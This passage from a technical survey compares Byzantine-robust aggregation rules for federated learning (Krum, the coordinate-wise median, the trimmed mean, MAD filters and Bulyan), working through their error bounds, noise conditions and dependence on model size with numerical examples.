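An honest client's score includes only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, but there are n − f − 1 other honest clients, so at least one of them is not among those neighbours. That client is at least as far away as every neighbour, including any malicious ones. The distances between honest updates therefore limit the honest client's score.

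The rule can select a malicious update only if that update's score is no higher than any honest update's. At least n − 2f − 2 of the malicious update's neighbours are honest, so a score this low means that it is about as close to them as honest updates are to one another. The proof requires n ≥ 2f + 3 so that at least one neighbour is honest.

Malicious clients can also influence Krum without having their own updates selected. In the nine-client example, suppose both malicious clients send 1.3. The honest client at 1.2 now has three neighbours at 1.3, and its score falls to 0.08, while the clients at 1.0 still score 0.10. Krum therefore outputs 1.2, an honest update that is farther from the honest mean than the malicious clients could push the median.

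### The noise condition

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's error is at most a multiple of the disagreement between honest clients. If that disagreement is large compared with the gradient, an error within this limit could still move the model in the wrong direction. They therefore define a further property, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which connects the error to training.

Suppose the honest updates are independent estimates of the true gradient g. A rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α below 90 degrees, if its expected output E[F] satisfies

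⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

whatever the f malicious clients send. The expression on the left is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. On average, then, the server still moves the model in a direction that reduces its error. The definition also limits how large the output can become, through its second, third and fourth moments.

Krum has this property if n ≥ 2f + 3 and

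η√d σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2(n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)]/(n − 2f − 2)).

Here √d σ is the typical length of the noise in one honest update. With n = 20 and f = 4, η is 9.55. For a model with a million parameters, σ must then be below about 1/9,550 of the gradient's length, which means the noise in a whole update must be at most about a tenth as long as the gradient. Clients can reduce σ by using larger batches, but halving it takes four times as many examples.

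Xie and colleagues prove the same property for the coordinate-wise median with η = √(n − f), and require only that f be below n/2. In the same setting η is 4, so σ must be below 1/4,000 of the gradient's length. For the mean of the n − f values nearest the median, η is √(10(n − f)), or 12.6, so σ must be below 1/12,650 of the gradient's length.

The differences between these figures come more from the proofs than from the rules. Xie and colleagues use only the fact that the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values, then bound the largest honest squared error by the sum of all 16 squared errors. The rank bound gives a better result. With n = 20 and f = 4, the median is at most the average of honest ranks 10 and 11, which is at most the average of the seven highest honest values. If the median is too high, those seven values are too high by at least as much on average. The median's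 squared error is therefore at most a seventh of the sum, and the same holds if the median is too low. This reduces η from 4 to √(16/7), about 1.5, and relaxes the requirement to about 1/1,500.

In Boussetta and colleagues' comparison, the bound on Krum's error grows in proportion to the number of clients, n, when the fraction of malicious clients is fixed, while the median's bound does not grow. This favours the median in large systems, although Krum's actual error may not grow with its bound.

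### Near convergence

The noise condition becomes harder to meet as training approaches a minimum, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from sampling different batches generally does not. Eventually the gradient is too small for the condition to hold, and malicious clients can then use the noise to bias the result.

Blanchard and colleagues' formal theorem states that the gradient converges to zero, but the proof assumes that the noise condition holds at every point, which forces σ to be zero wherever the gradient is zero. They acknowledge that, realistically, training only reaches an "almost flat" region where the gradient's length is at most η√d σ. If the noise in an update has length 1, the guarantee for Krum with n = 20 and f = 4 no longer holds once the gradient is shorter than 9.55. For the median, the threshold is 4, or about 1.5 with the rank bound.

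Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that real training often violates the assumption of vanishing noise. They avoid the assumption by having each client send its momentum, a running average of its gradients.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, found that no aggregation rule can satisfy the condition throughout training if honest clients add random noise of a fixed size to protect their data, because the noise remains however small the gradient becomes. They replace the condition with a relaxed version that applies only while the gradient is longer than some threshold, and prove that training reduces the gradient's length to roughly that threshold.

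The condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary, so when it fails, an operator loses the guarantee but training may still work. In simulations by Guerraoui and colleagues, models reached reasonable accuracy even when the relaxed version of the condition did not hold. The researchers suggest that the attacks in use are weaker than the worst case.

### Corruption spread across clients

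The proofs for Krum assume at most f bad clients, so they don't cover corruption that affects different clients in different coordinates. Xie and colleagues define dimensional Byzantine resilience as resistance to up to f corrupted values in each coordinate. The coordinate-wise median has this property under the same noise condition as before. Its proof treats each coordinate separately, so it doesn't matter which client sent a bad value.

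No rule that outputs one client's vector can have this property. To prove this, Xie and colleagues corrupt the first coordinate of the first client's update, the second coordinate of the second client's, and so on. Every update then contains a bad value, even though no coordinate has more than one. Whichever update the rule selects, its bad value can be large enough to make the output point against the true gradient.

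With 20 clients and a million parameters, this takes only 20 bad numbers out of 20 million. The median stays within the range of the honest values in every coordinate even when up to nine of the 20 values in each are bad, or nine million in total.

The construction also defeats rules that average whole updates, such as Multi-Krum and FedTether. Their weights add up to one, so at least one corrupted update gets a weight of 1/n or more, and its bad entry can be as large as the attacker likes. A MAD filter that tests each coordinate separately does not have this weakness.

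How much this matters depends on where the corruption occurs. Boussetta and colleagues argue that encryption and digital signatures can prevent tampering in transit, which would restore the simpler assumption that bad values come from a few bad clients. Signatures would not help if a client's faulty memory altered a value before the client signed the update.

### Comparing the rules on one scale

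Byzantine resilience depends on the distribution of honest updates, which makes rules hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a criterion that involves no probability. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the members of S),

where x̄ is the mean of the group. The squared error is thus at most κ times the variance within the group, and a smaller κ is better. The inequality must hold for every group of that size because the server doesn't know which one is honest. For rules that treat each coordinate separately, it is enough to prove the inequality for single numbers, so κ does not depend on d. Some earlier definitions gave bounds that contained √d.

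No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f clients send 0 and the other f send 1. The clients that sent 0 might be the honest ones, and they agree exactly, so the rule must output 0. But the f clients that sent 1 might instead be honest, with the f malicious clients among those that sent 0. The rule still outputs 0, but the honest mean is now f/(n − f), and dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives f/(n − 2f).

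The table gives the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues prove and what the rank bounds imply. Their version of Krum differs slightly from the original in that each score includes the n − f nearest vectors, counting the client's own.

| Rule | κ from Allouah and colleagues | With n = 20, f = 4 | From rank bounds, n = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | – |
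| Trimmed mean, f off each end | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.11 | 1.29 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.11 | – |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8 | – |
| MAD filter per coordinate, cutoff 3 | – | – | between 4.1 and 128 |

The rank bounds show that no rule can do better than the trimmed mean on this measure. With n = 20 and f = 4, the trimmed mean is at most the mean of the 12 highest honest values. If it is too high by D, those 12 values average at least D above the honest mean, so the other four honest values average at least 3D below it. The honest variance is then at least (12D² + 4 × 9D²)/16 = 3D². The squared error is therefore at most a third of the variance, which is the lower limit for any rule. The factor of 6 in the published formula comes from the method of proof.

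The same argument with the seven highest honest values limits the median's squared error to 9/7, or about 1.29, times the honest variance. This limit can also be reached. If nine honest clients send 0, while the other seven honest clients and the four malicious clients send 1, the median is 1 and the honest mean is 7/16, so the squared error is exactly 9/7 of the variance.

If the four malicious clients in this case send 5.44 instead, they pass a MAD filter with a cutoff of 3, and the squared error is about 4.1 times the honest variance, three times the worst case for the median. The rank bounds put the median within 1.13 honest standard deviations of the honest mean and limit the MAD to 2.29 honest standard deviations. Every value the filter keeps is therefore within about 11.3 honest standard deviations of the honest mean, so κ is at most 128. The true worst case is probably far lower,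 but this bound shows that the filter has a finite κ.

Krum's κ cannot be below 1, no matter how few clients are malicious. If all the honest vectors are equally far from their mean, and the malicious clients copy some of them, Krum must output a vector whose squared error equals the variance. The true value for n = 20 and f = 4 is therefore between 1 and 8.

The choice of criterion can also change the ranking. Farhadkhani and colleagues measured a rule's error relative to the largest distance between two honest updates. For large models with n = 20 and f = 4, their formulas give 2.0 for the trimmed mean, 2.2 for a variant of Krum and 5.0 for the median. Krum looks much better than the median by that measure, but slightly worse by Allouah and colleagues' published values of κ.

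### Guessing the number of malicious clients

The trimmed mean reaches the lower limit only if the server knows f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the server has to use a guess, f̂.

If the guess is too low, the error can be unlimited. Chen and colleagues prove that for any f̂ there is a rule that is robust to f̂ malicious clients but not to any larger number, and that training with such a rule can diverge. The trimmed mean is an example, as its breakdown point implies. The theorem does not show that every rule fails this way.

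If the guess is too high, the error stays limited but the limit is worse. Any rule that is robust to f̂ malicious clients has

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂)

when f of them are actually malicious. The reason is the same as before: a rule that must be able to ignore f̂ clients will also ignore f̂ honest clients that disagree with the rest. With n = 20 and f = 4, the limit is 0.33 for a correct guess, 0.60 for a guess of six and 1.29 for a guess of nine. Even with no malicious clients, a guess of four gives 0.25, whereas a plain average has no error.

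Chen and colleagues show that Krum comes within a factor of 84 of this limit when each update is first averaged with its neighbours. By the rank argument, the trimmed mean reaches the limit exactly. The median does too, since with 20 clients it equals a trimmed mean that removes nine values from each end. Using the median therefore amounts to always assuming the largest possible number of malicious clients, so in this setting its worst-case κ is almost four times as high as that of a trimmed mean set for the correct number.

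Krum's worst-case bound improves only slightly when fewer clients are malicious than the server expected. Chen and colleagues' bound is 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂), where n is the number of clients, f is the number that are malicious, and f̂ is the server's guess of f. With 20 clients and a guess of four, the bound is 8 if four clients are malicious and 7.5 if none are.

Chen and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In the runs with an attack, four malicious clients sent random noise. The table shows accuracy when the honest clients had similar mixes of classes and when they had very different ones.

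| Values removed from each end | Similar data, none malicious | Similar data, four malicious | Different data, none malicious | Different data, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 10.0% | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 25.7% | 51.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Underestimating the number of malicious clients by one was disastrous, even though the noise was as likely to be positive as negative. Trimming three values from each end could leave an extreme value behind only where all four malicious values fell on the same side, which would happen in one coordinate in eight if the noise entries were independent. Overestimating the number by three lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when the clients had similar data, but by almost 11 points when their data were very different.

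When clients had very different data and the server removed the four highest and four lowest values in each coordinate, accuracy was higher with four malicious clients than with none. The worst-case formula predicts the opposite, but it assumes the most harmful attack, and these clients sent random noise. Noise tends to produce extreme values, so much of what the server removed was probably noise. With no malicious clients, all eight values it removed were honest.

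## Statistical proofs: how much accuracy survives when clients share one distribution

The worst-case bounds take the honest updates as given and limit how far malicious clients can move the output from the mean of those updates. They don't show how good the trained model will be, because that depends on the data behind the honest updates. Yin and colleagues assume that every honest client draws data from the same distribution. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* that the original analyses of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all make this assumption.

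### The setting

Each of n clients holds s data points, all drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and a fraction ε of the clients are malicious. The goal is to find the parameters w* that minimise the expected loss on a new data point, not just the loss on the clients' data.

In each round, every honest client computes the gradient of its average loss over its s data points. The server takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the gradients it receives and uses the result to take one gradient step. The clients reuse the same data in every round, so extra rounds add no new information and some error always remains.

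Let τ be the standard deviation of one coordinate of the gradient from a single data point. An honest update averages s of these gradients, so the standard deviation of that coordinate in the update is σ = τ/√s.

### The error rates

Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, training ends within a constant multiple of these distances from w*, leaving out logarithms and the number of parameters:

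median: ε/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s

trimmed mean: ε/√s + 1/√(ns)

The trimmed mean's first term is β/√s, where β is the fraction the server removes from each end. This term has the form above if β is a fixed multiple of ε.

These distances apply to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some parabola in every direction and so have a single minimum. For other convex losses, similar expressions bound the excess loss. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they bound only the length of the gradient in the round where it is smallest.

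The term 1/√(ns) is the ordinary sampling error from ns data points, and it remains even if every client is honest. The term ε/√s is the error malicious clients can add, roughly ε standard deviations of the honest updates. It shrinks when each client has more data, because the honest updates then agree more closely, but not when more clients join and the malicious fraction stays the same. The term 1/s comes from skewness and affects only the median.

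The table shows the terms for 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, in multiples of τ and with constants left out.

| Data points per client, s | ε/√s | 1/√(ns) | 1/s | Trimmed mean, total | Median, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0316 | 0.0316 | 0.1000 | 0.063 | 0.163 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.0063 | 0.0073 |

When each client has 1,000 data points, the skewness term is the smallest of the three. A client training alone would have an error of about 0.032, so federated training is four or five times as accurate despite the attackers. When each client has ten data points, the skewness term is larger than the other two combined.

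### Why the median pays for skewness

The median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. In the earlier example of exponentially distributed values with a mean of 1, the median was 0.69. If each client instead averages ten data points from that distribution, the median of the updates is 0.967, and with 100 it is 0.997. When each client averages s points, the median falls short of the mean by about 1/(3s).

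When each client averages s points, the standard deviation of its average falls by a factor of √s. Averaging also makes the distribution more symmetric, so the gap between median and mean, measured in standard deviations, falls by a factor of √s too. The gap itself therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/s. Adding clients doesn't reduce it, because the median across clients converges to the distribution's median rather than its mean.

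Skewness also shifts the trimmed mean, but trimming removes only a fraction β of the values from each end, so the resulting error is at most of order β/√s, which the bound already includes.

If honest updates are roughly normal and a tenth of clients are malicious, the attackers can shift the median by about 0.14σ. In the exponential example, skewness causes a larger error than this only when clients have fewer than about six data points each. Comparing the rates without their constants would put that threshold at 100.

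Some gradients, such as those for a rare word's parameters in a language model, are much more skewed than that. Suppose such a gradient is 1 for one data point in 1,000 and 0 for the rest. With 100 data points per client, about 90 per cent of honest clients send 0, so the median stays at 0 however many clients take part. Clients would need about 693 data points each before half of them held an example of the word. With many clients, averaging after removing the highest and lowest 10 per cent of values also gives 0, since only 9.5 per cent of honest clients send anything else.

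### The proof

Yin and colleagues begin with one coordinate and a fixed model. They show that, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2t), the median differs from the true gradient by at most

Cσ(ε + √(t/(n(1 − ε))) + 0.4748γ/√s),

where γ is the absolute skewness, the average of |X − μ|³ divided by τ³ for a single data point's gradient X with mean μ.

The bracket is the sum of three errors in rank. Malicious clients can change the share of values below any point by at most ε. Chance can change the honest clients' share by at most the square-root term. The last term comes from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of an average can be from normal.

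The factor C converts rank into distance. Normal values are dense near the centre, so a change of one percentage point in rank moves the median by only about 0.025σ. C is about 4 if the bracketed expression is at most a third. Earlier arguments, which did not use the normal approximation, showed only that the median is about as accurate as a single honest client.

Absolute skewness is at least 1 even for symmetric data. The bound therefore charges symmetric distributions for an error that their medians don't have.

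The bound must also hold throughout training. Clients reuse their data, so the model in later rounds depends on the same data points that produce the next gradients. Yin and colleagues therefore prove the bound for every possible model at once, by checking a fine grid of models and using the smoothness of the loss to cover the models in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so t has to grow in proportion to d. Each round of gradient descent shrinks the distance to w* by a fixed factor and adds a limited error, so the distance settles at a multiple of that error.

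The trimmed mean needs only a counting argument. If β is at least ε, every malicious value that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest ones. The server removes at most 2βn honest values and keeps at most βn malicious ones, so the error is at most

(V + 3βU)/(1 − 2β),

where V is the error of the honest mean and U is the largest error of any honest client. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves a very similar lemma without assuming that honest clients share a distribution.

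### The lower bound

Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of ε/√s + √(d/(ns)), even with normally distributed data and unlimited communication. The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible dependence on ε, n and s. The median does too when s is at least about as large as n.

The ε term comes from two situations that the server can't tell apart. Suppose a tenth of clients are malicious, and the true gradient in one coordinate is either 0 or 0.28σ. The malicious clients can choose their values so that the overall distribution of updates is the same in both cases, so whatever the server outputs is wrong by at least 0.14σ in one of them.

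This equals the largest shift that attackers can cause in the median when there are many clients, so no rule has a smaller worst-case shift than the median for normal data in one coordinate. Attackers can move a trimmed mean with β = 0.1 by 0.21σ. The trimmed mean ranked first under the worst-case criterion κ because κ also covers honest values with a gap in the middle, which normal data do not have. With such a gap, a small change in rank can move the median a long way.

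### What the rules need to know

For the median, Yin and colleagues assume that gradients have bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness.

To bound U, the largest honest error, the proof for the trimmed mean assumes that gradients are sub-exponential, which means that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. As in the worst-case analysis, the trimmed mean needs an estimate of ε, unlike the median.

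### The price without attackers

On normal data with no attackers, the median is about 64 per cent (2/π) as efficient as the mean, so a server using the median would need about 157 clients to match the precision of a mean over 100. This loss of efficiency appears only in the constants of the error rates.

The next table compares the rules for normal honest updates in one coordinate, calculated for a large number of clients.

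| Rule | Largest shift with 10% malicious | Efficiency with none malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Unlimited | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.14σ | 64% |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 0.21σ | 94% |
| MAD filter, cutoff 3 | 0.36σ | 97% |

Of the three robust rules, the MAD filter is the most precise when all clients are honest, but it is also the easiest to bias when a tenth of them are dishonest.

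*Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) raises the median's efficiency to as much as 3/π, or 95.5 per cent. The server starts from the median, converts each client's distance from it into a percentile of the normal distribution, and uses the average percentile to correct the median. Every percentile lies between 0 and 100, which limits the influence of any single client. However, the method needs an estimate of σ from a trusted machine with its own data, which a federated server may not have.

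The 64 per cent figure also applies only when the number of clients is small compared with the number of data points each one holds. Otherwise, the bias from skewness can outweigh the random error.

### More clients than parameters

The theorem for the median applies only if

ε + √(d log(1 + nsLD)/(n(1 − ε))) + 0.4748γ/√s

is below one half by some fixed margin. Here L measures how quickly gradients can change as the parameters change, D is the diameter of the region of allowed parameters, and γ is now the largest absolute skewness in any coordinate. Even if the other two terms were zero, the square root alone would require n to exceed 4d times the logarithm.

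For McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition model, which has 1,663,370 parameters, Yin and colleagues' theorem requires more than 6.6 million clients before multiplying by the logarithm. A logistic regression on the same images has 7,850 parameters and would need at least 31,400 clients before that multiplication. With 60,000 training images and LD = 1, the logarithm is about 11, which raises the logistic regression's requirement to roughly 345,000 clients, or almost six per image. Both rules worked well in Yin and colleagues' experiments with 40 clients for logistic regression and ten for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't explain those results.

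The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound contains a factor of d, so it is just as uninformative for a large network.

The skewness term can also require a lot of data. For one linear regression problem, Yin and colleagues prove that the absolute skewness is at most 480, and at that value the condition would require more than 207,000 data points per client. The true value at the optimum is about 1.6, for which three data points would be enough. For the rare word, however, the condition is realistic. The absolute skewness is about 32, so the condition requires about 900 data points per client, and the median does fail below 693.

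Yin and colleagues' one-round algorithm has a milder condition. Each client trains to completion on its own data and sends only its final parameters, and the server takes their coordinate-wise median. The error has the same three terms, but the proof doesn't have to cover every possible model, so d log(1 + nsLD) in the condition becomes ½ log(nsd). With 200 clients, 1,000 data points per client, a tenth of clients malicious and 1,663,370 parameters, the condition's first two terms add up to 0.37, which leaves 0.13 for skewness.

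But the proof covers only quadratic losses, and each honest client's loss must have a unique minimum. In linear regression, a client therefore needs at least as many data points as the model has parameters. The one-round theorem needs far fewer clients but can need far more data per client, and it doesn't cover neural networks either.

### Krum

Krum's original analysis contains no equally direct result. Yin and colleagues point out that Blanchard and colleagues don't calculate the error for a fixed number of data points. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves Krum out of its table of rates because Krum's setting and assumptions are too different.

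Krum by definition outputs a single client's update. In a model with many parameters, the noise in different honest updates points in nearly unrelated directions, so no honest update is much closer to the true gradient than any other. Krum's typical error is therefore about σ per coordinate, or τ/√s, and unlike the 1/√(ns) term, it does not shrink as more clients take part.

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and normally distributed honest updates, attackers who send extremely high values leave the median with a typical error of about 0.19σ per coordinate. Krum would ignore those clients, but its error would still be about five times as large. Allouah and colleagues' worst-case bound on the error of a Krum variant is about 2.6 times the typical noise in an honest update, and it doesn't shrink with more clients. Multi-Krum recovers much of the lost precision by averaging many updates.

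### Weaker assumptions

Zhu and colleagues drop the assumptions about skewness and tails and require only that the gradient's variance is bounded in every direction. The unavoidable damage from malicious clients then rises from order ε/√s to order √(ε/s). With a tenth of clients malicious, it rises from 0.1σ to 0.32σ, ignoring constants.

The rare word example shows why. If the server discards the 9.5 per cent of clients that send a nonzero value, its error is 0.32σ. But malicious clients could have sent the same values for a word that no honest client uses, and no rule can be accurate in both cases. Limits on skewness or tails rule out such distributions unless s is large.

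de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, show that the skewness penalty is real. They study an attacker who can alter a fraction α of individual data points, after which an analyst divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median. Each altered point can spoil a whole block, so with s points per block, up to a fraction αs of the blocks may be bad. Putting ε = αs into the median's rate gives

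α√s + 1/s.

The best block size is then of order α^(−2/3), and the error is of order α^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the median of block means achieves this rate for distributions with light tails and can't do better. A trimmed mean of the individual data points has a smaller error, of order α√log(1/α). For α = 0.001, the two errors are 0.01 and 0.0026, ignoring constants. For a class of symmetric distributions, which have no skewness, the median of block means reaches the optimal order, α.

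They also report that a trimmed mean of individual points is optimal for distributions with finite variance. This suggests that Yin and colleagues' proof requires the sub-exponential assumption more than trimming itself does. The result doesn't transfer directly to federated learning, where the server receives only the clients' averages and a malicious client controls all of its own data.

For non-convex losses, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good model. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that malicious clients can trap training near a saddle point, where the gradient is small but the loss can still fall in some direction. The paper's remedy adds random perturbations to the parameters and provably reaches an approximate local minimum, with the same dependence on ε, n and s for both rules.

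Other work reduces the number of rounds or parameters that matter. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, obtain similar rates for convex losses in fewer rounds by having one honest machine do more of the optimisation on its own data. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026) apply this approach to sparse linear models, in which only k of the d parameters are nonzero, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*. With enough rounds, their bound for the median is of order

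√(k log d/(ns)) + ε√(k/s) + √k/s.

With a million parameters of which ten are nonzero, k log d is only 138. The data noise can also be fairly heavy-tailed. But the median still has its 1/s term, and the trimmed mean still needs β to be at least ε. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ε is usually unknown.

Simulations in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), in which malicious clients reversed the signs of their gradients, are consistent with this. Under both rules, the error fell quickly and then levelled off. With more data per client, the error generally started lower and ended within a narrower range. The two rules differed little.

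Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* that the error falls towards 4κζ, where κ measures the robustness of the aggregation rule and ζ measures how much the honest clients' true gradients differ. If those gradients are identical, the error goes to zero despite the attackers, which seems to contradict the lower bound.

The difference is that their clients can draw fresh random gradients in every round, and averaging these over time removes the noise that malicious clients exploit. If each client instead has a fixed set of s data points, its gradient keeps its own sampling error in every round. Honest gradients therefore differ by an amount proportional to 1/√s even though the data come from one distribution, so ζ is not zero.

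## Why the error grows with the number of parameters

The error rates in the previous section left out the number of parameters, d. A robust rule can limit the error in each coordinate to a fraction of σ, but these errors add up across a model's many coordinates.

The calculations below all assume 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a model with a million parameters. Each honest update is the true gradient plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

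### Adding up the coordinates

When a fifth of clients are malicious, they can shift the median of one coordinate by up to 0.32σ. If they do so in every coordinate, the whole output moves by

√1,000,000 × 0.319σ = 319σ.

An average of the 80 honest updates would have a sampling error of σ/√80 in each coordinate, or 112σ in total. The median has a sampling error of about 143σ. Together with the shift, this gives a typical error of about 350σ, roughly three times the error of the honest average.

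Both errors grow with √d, so this ratio depends on the number of clients and not on the size of the model. With 100,000 clients, the honest average would be off by only 3.5σ, but the median could still shift by 319σ. With about a dozen clients, the shift and the honest sampling error are equal. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) calls the standard robust methods unsuitable for large modern models because their errors grow with d. That seems too strong for a single round with few clients, where even a perfect defence would leave a large error.

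The median's disadvantage grows over many rounds, because attackers can push in the same direction every time, while honest clients' noise partly cancels if they draw fresh batches each round. After 100 equal steps, the honest average's errors would add up to about 1,120σ, compared with 31,900σ for the median's shifts.

The harm from a shift of 319σ also depends on the length of the gradient. If every added parameter had the same gradient and noise as the existing ones, the gradient's length would also grow with √d, and the shift would do no more harm in a larger model. The harm grows when most of the added parameters contribute noise but little gradient.

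### How small the error could be

When a fifth of clients are malicious, an error of at least 0.32σ in one coordinate is unavoidable, because the server can't tell apart the two situations described in the previous section.

The same argument applies to whole vectors and still gives 0.32σ, because the overlap between two normal distributions with equal spread depends only on the distance between their centres, not on the number of other coordinates. An error of 0.32σ is therefore unavoidable for the entire vector, but the median's error can be a thousand times larger.

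Zhu and colleagues show that some rules come close to this. If the noise has a variance of at most σ² in every direction, these rules can keep the error that malicious clients add to order √ε σ, with no factor of d. That is 0.45σ in the example, ignoring constants. They also cite a proof that, under the same assumption, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can all have errors of order √(εd) σ, or 447σ in the example.

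Sampling error grows with the number of parameters, d, even under an ideal rule. With 100 clients, such a rule would reduce the total error from about 350σ to a little over 112σ. The potential reduction is much larger with 100,000 clients.

### Malicious updates at an ordinary distance

Judging whole updates by their distance from a centre doesn't avoid the problem. The noise in an honest update almost always has a length close to √d σ, or 1,000σ. If the server knew the true centre, a MAD filter with a cutoff of three could reject any client whose distance was outside roughly 998σ to 1,002σ, but a malicious update 1,000σ from the centre would still pass. Honest deviations point in unrelated directions, so they largely cancel in the average. If a fifth of clients all deviate by 1,000σ in the same direction, they shift the average by 200σ.

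FedTether is more permissive because the floor on its scale lets it accept distances up to about 1.58 times the typical one without penalty. A fifth of clients could therefore shift its average by about 316σ. The shift could be somewhat larger because FedTether measures distance from the coordinate-wise median, which also shifts.

Krum compares updates with one another instead of with a centre, but the distances still don't distinguish this attack from honest updates. In high dimensions, the noise in any two honest updates is almost at right angles, so they are about 1,414σ apart. A malicious update 1,000σ from the mean is also about 1,414σ from each honest one. Krum's proof doesn't rule out selecting this update, because it guarantees only that a selected malicious update is about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

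Colluding clients can also send updates that are much closer to one another than honest updates are, which lowers their Krum scores. Krum then outputs a malicious update. The error is still about 1,000σ, as it would be without an attack, but the attackers choose its direction. If Multi-Krum averages the 80 updates with the lowest scores, it includes all 20 malicious ones, which shift its output by 250σ.

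The table compares these shifts with the largest ones for rules that treat each coordinate separately. The figures for those rules and the geometric median assume many clients.

| Rule | Shift of the whole vector |
|---|---|
| Average after a whole-client distance filter | 200σ |
| Multi-Krum, m = 80 | 250σ |
| Geometric median | 258σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 319σ |
| Trimmed mean, a fifth off each end | 424σ |
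| MAD filter per coordinate, cutoff 3 | 890σ |
| Krum | 1,000σ |

The per-coordinate MAD filter does badly because it accepts updates whose values are more than four standard deviations from the center in every coordinate at once. Such updates are over four times as long as honest ones, so a second test on each client's total distance would catch them. That test would not protect the median, because the malicious updates that shift it by 319σ can be shorter than honest ones.

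### A large error in one coordinate

A malicious client can put all of its deviation into one coordinate instead of spreading it over a million. Euclidean distance is computed from the sum of squared differences, so an update that differs from the mean by 1,000σ in one coordinate and matches it in all the others is as far from the mean as a typical honest update. A distance-based rule can accept it even though no honest client would send such a value for that parameter.

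In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue that convergence does not guarantee a good model. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, attackers who can make large changes to a few parameters may steer training towards a point where the gradient is small but the model performs badly. They also prove that the margin existing aggregation rules leave to attackers grows at least like the p-th root of d, where d is the number of parameters and p is the power to which the distance measure raises each coordinate's difference. For Euclidean distance, p is 2, so the margin grows at least like √d.

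Their remedy, Bulyan, combines the two kinds of rule. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the update it picks each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values nearest their median. This requires n ≥ 4f + 3. In the example, Bulyan selects 60 updates and averages 20 values per coordinate. Even if all 20 malicious updates pass the first stage with a value 1,000σ too high for one parameter, the median of the 60 values and the 20 values nearest to it are all honest.

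El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces the attackers' margin in each coordinate to order 1/√d, relative to the length of the whole update. The noise in an honest update has length √d σ, so the bound allows an error of order σ per coordinate. Errors of that size in every coordinate still give a total error of order √d σ.

Bulyan's first stage can make its second stage less robust. If all 20 malicious updates survive the first stage, they make up a third of the 60 that remain instead of a fifth of the original 100. Attackers can then shift the median of a normally distributed parameter by 0.67σ instead of 0.32σ. Bulyan therefore prevents a very large error in any one parameter, but small errors can still accumulate across parameters.

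Bulyan also discards a lot of honest information. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) proposed a faster variant, multi-Bulyan. They proved that it keeps the stronger form of resilience and learns at (n − f)/n of the speed of plain averaging, which is 80 per cent in the example.

### Why some theorems contain √d and others don't

Several theorems about the median contain a factor of √d, while others don't contain d. The error sizes they give are mostly consistent but are in different units.

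The κ that Allouah and colleagues use does not contain d, but it multiplies the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. That average is dσ², so the bound still grows with d. A shift of 319σ is only about a third of an honest update's typical distance from the mean, well within their bound.

Zhu and colleagues instead use the largest variance in any single direction. In the example, this variance is σ² however many parameters the model has, so the √d has to appear explicitly.

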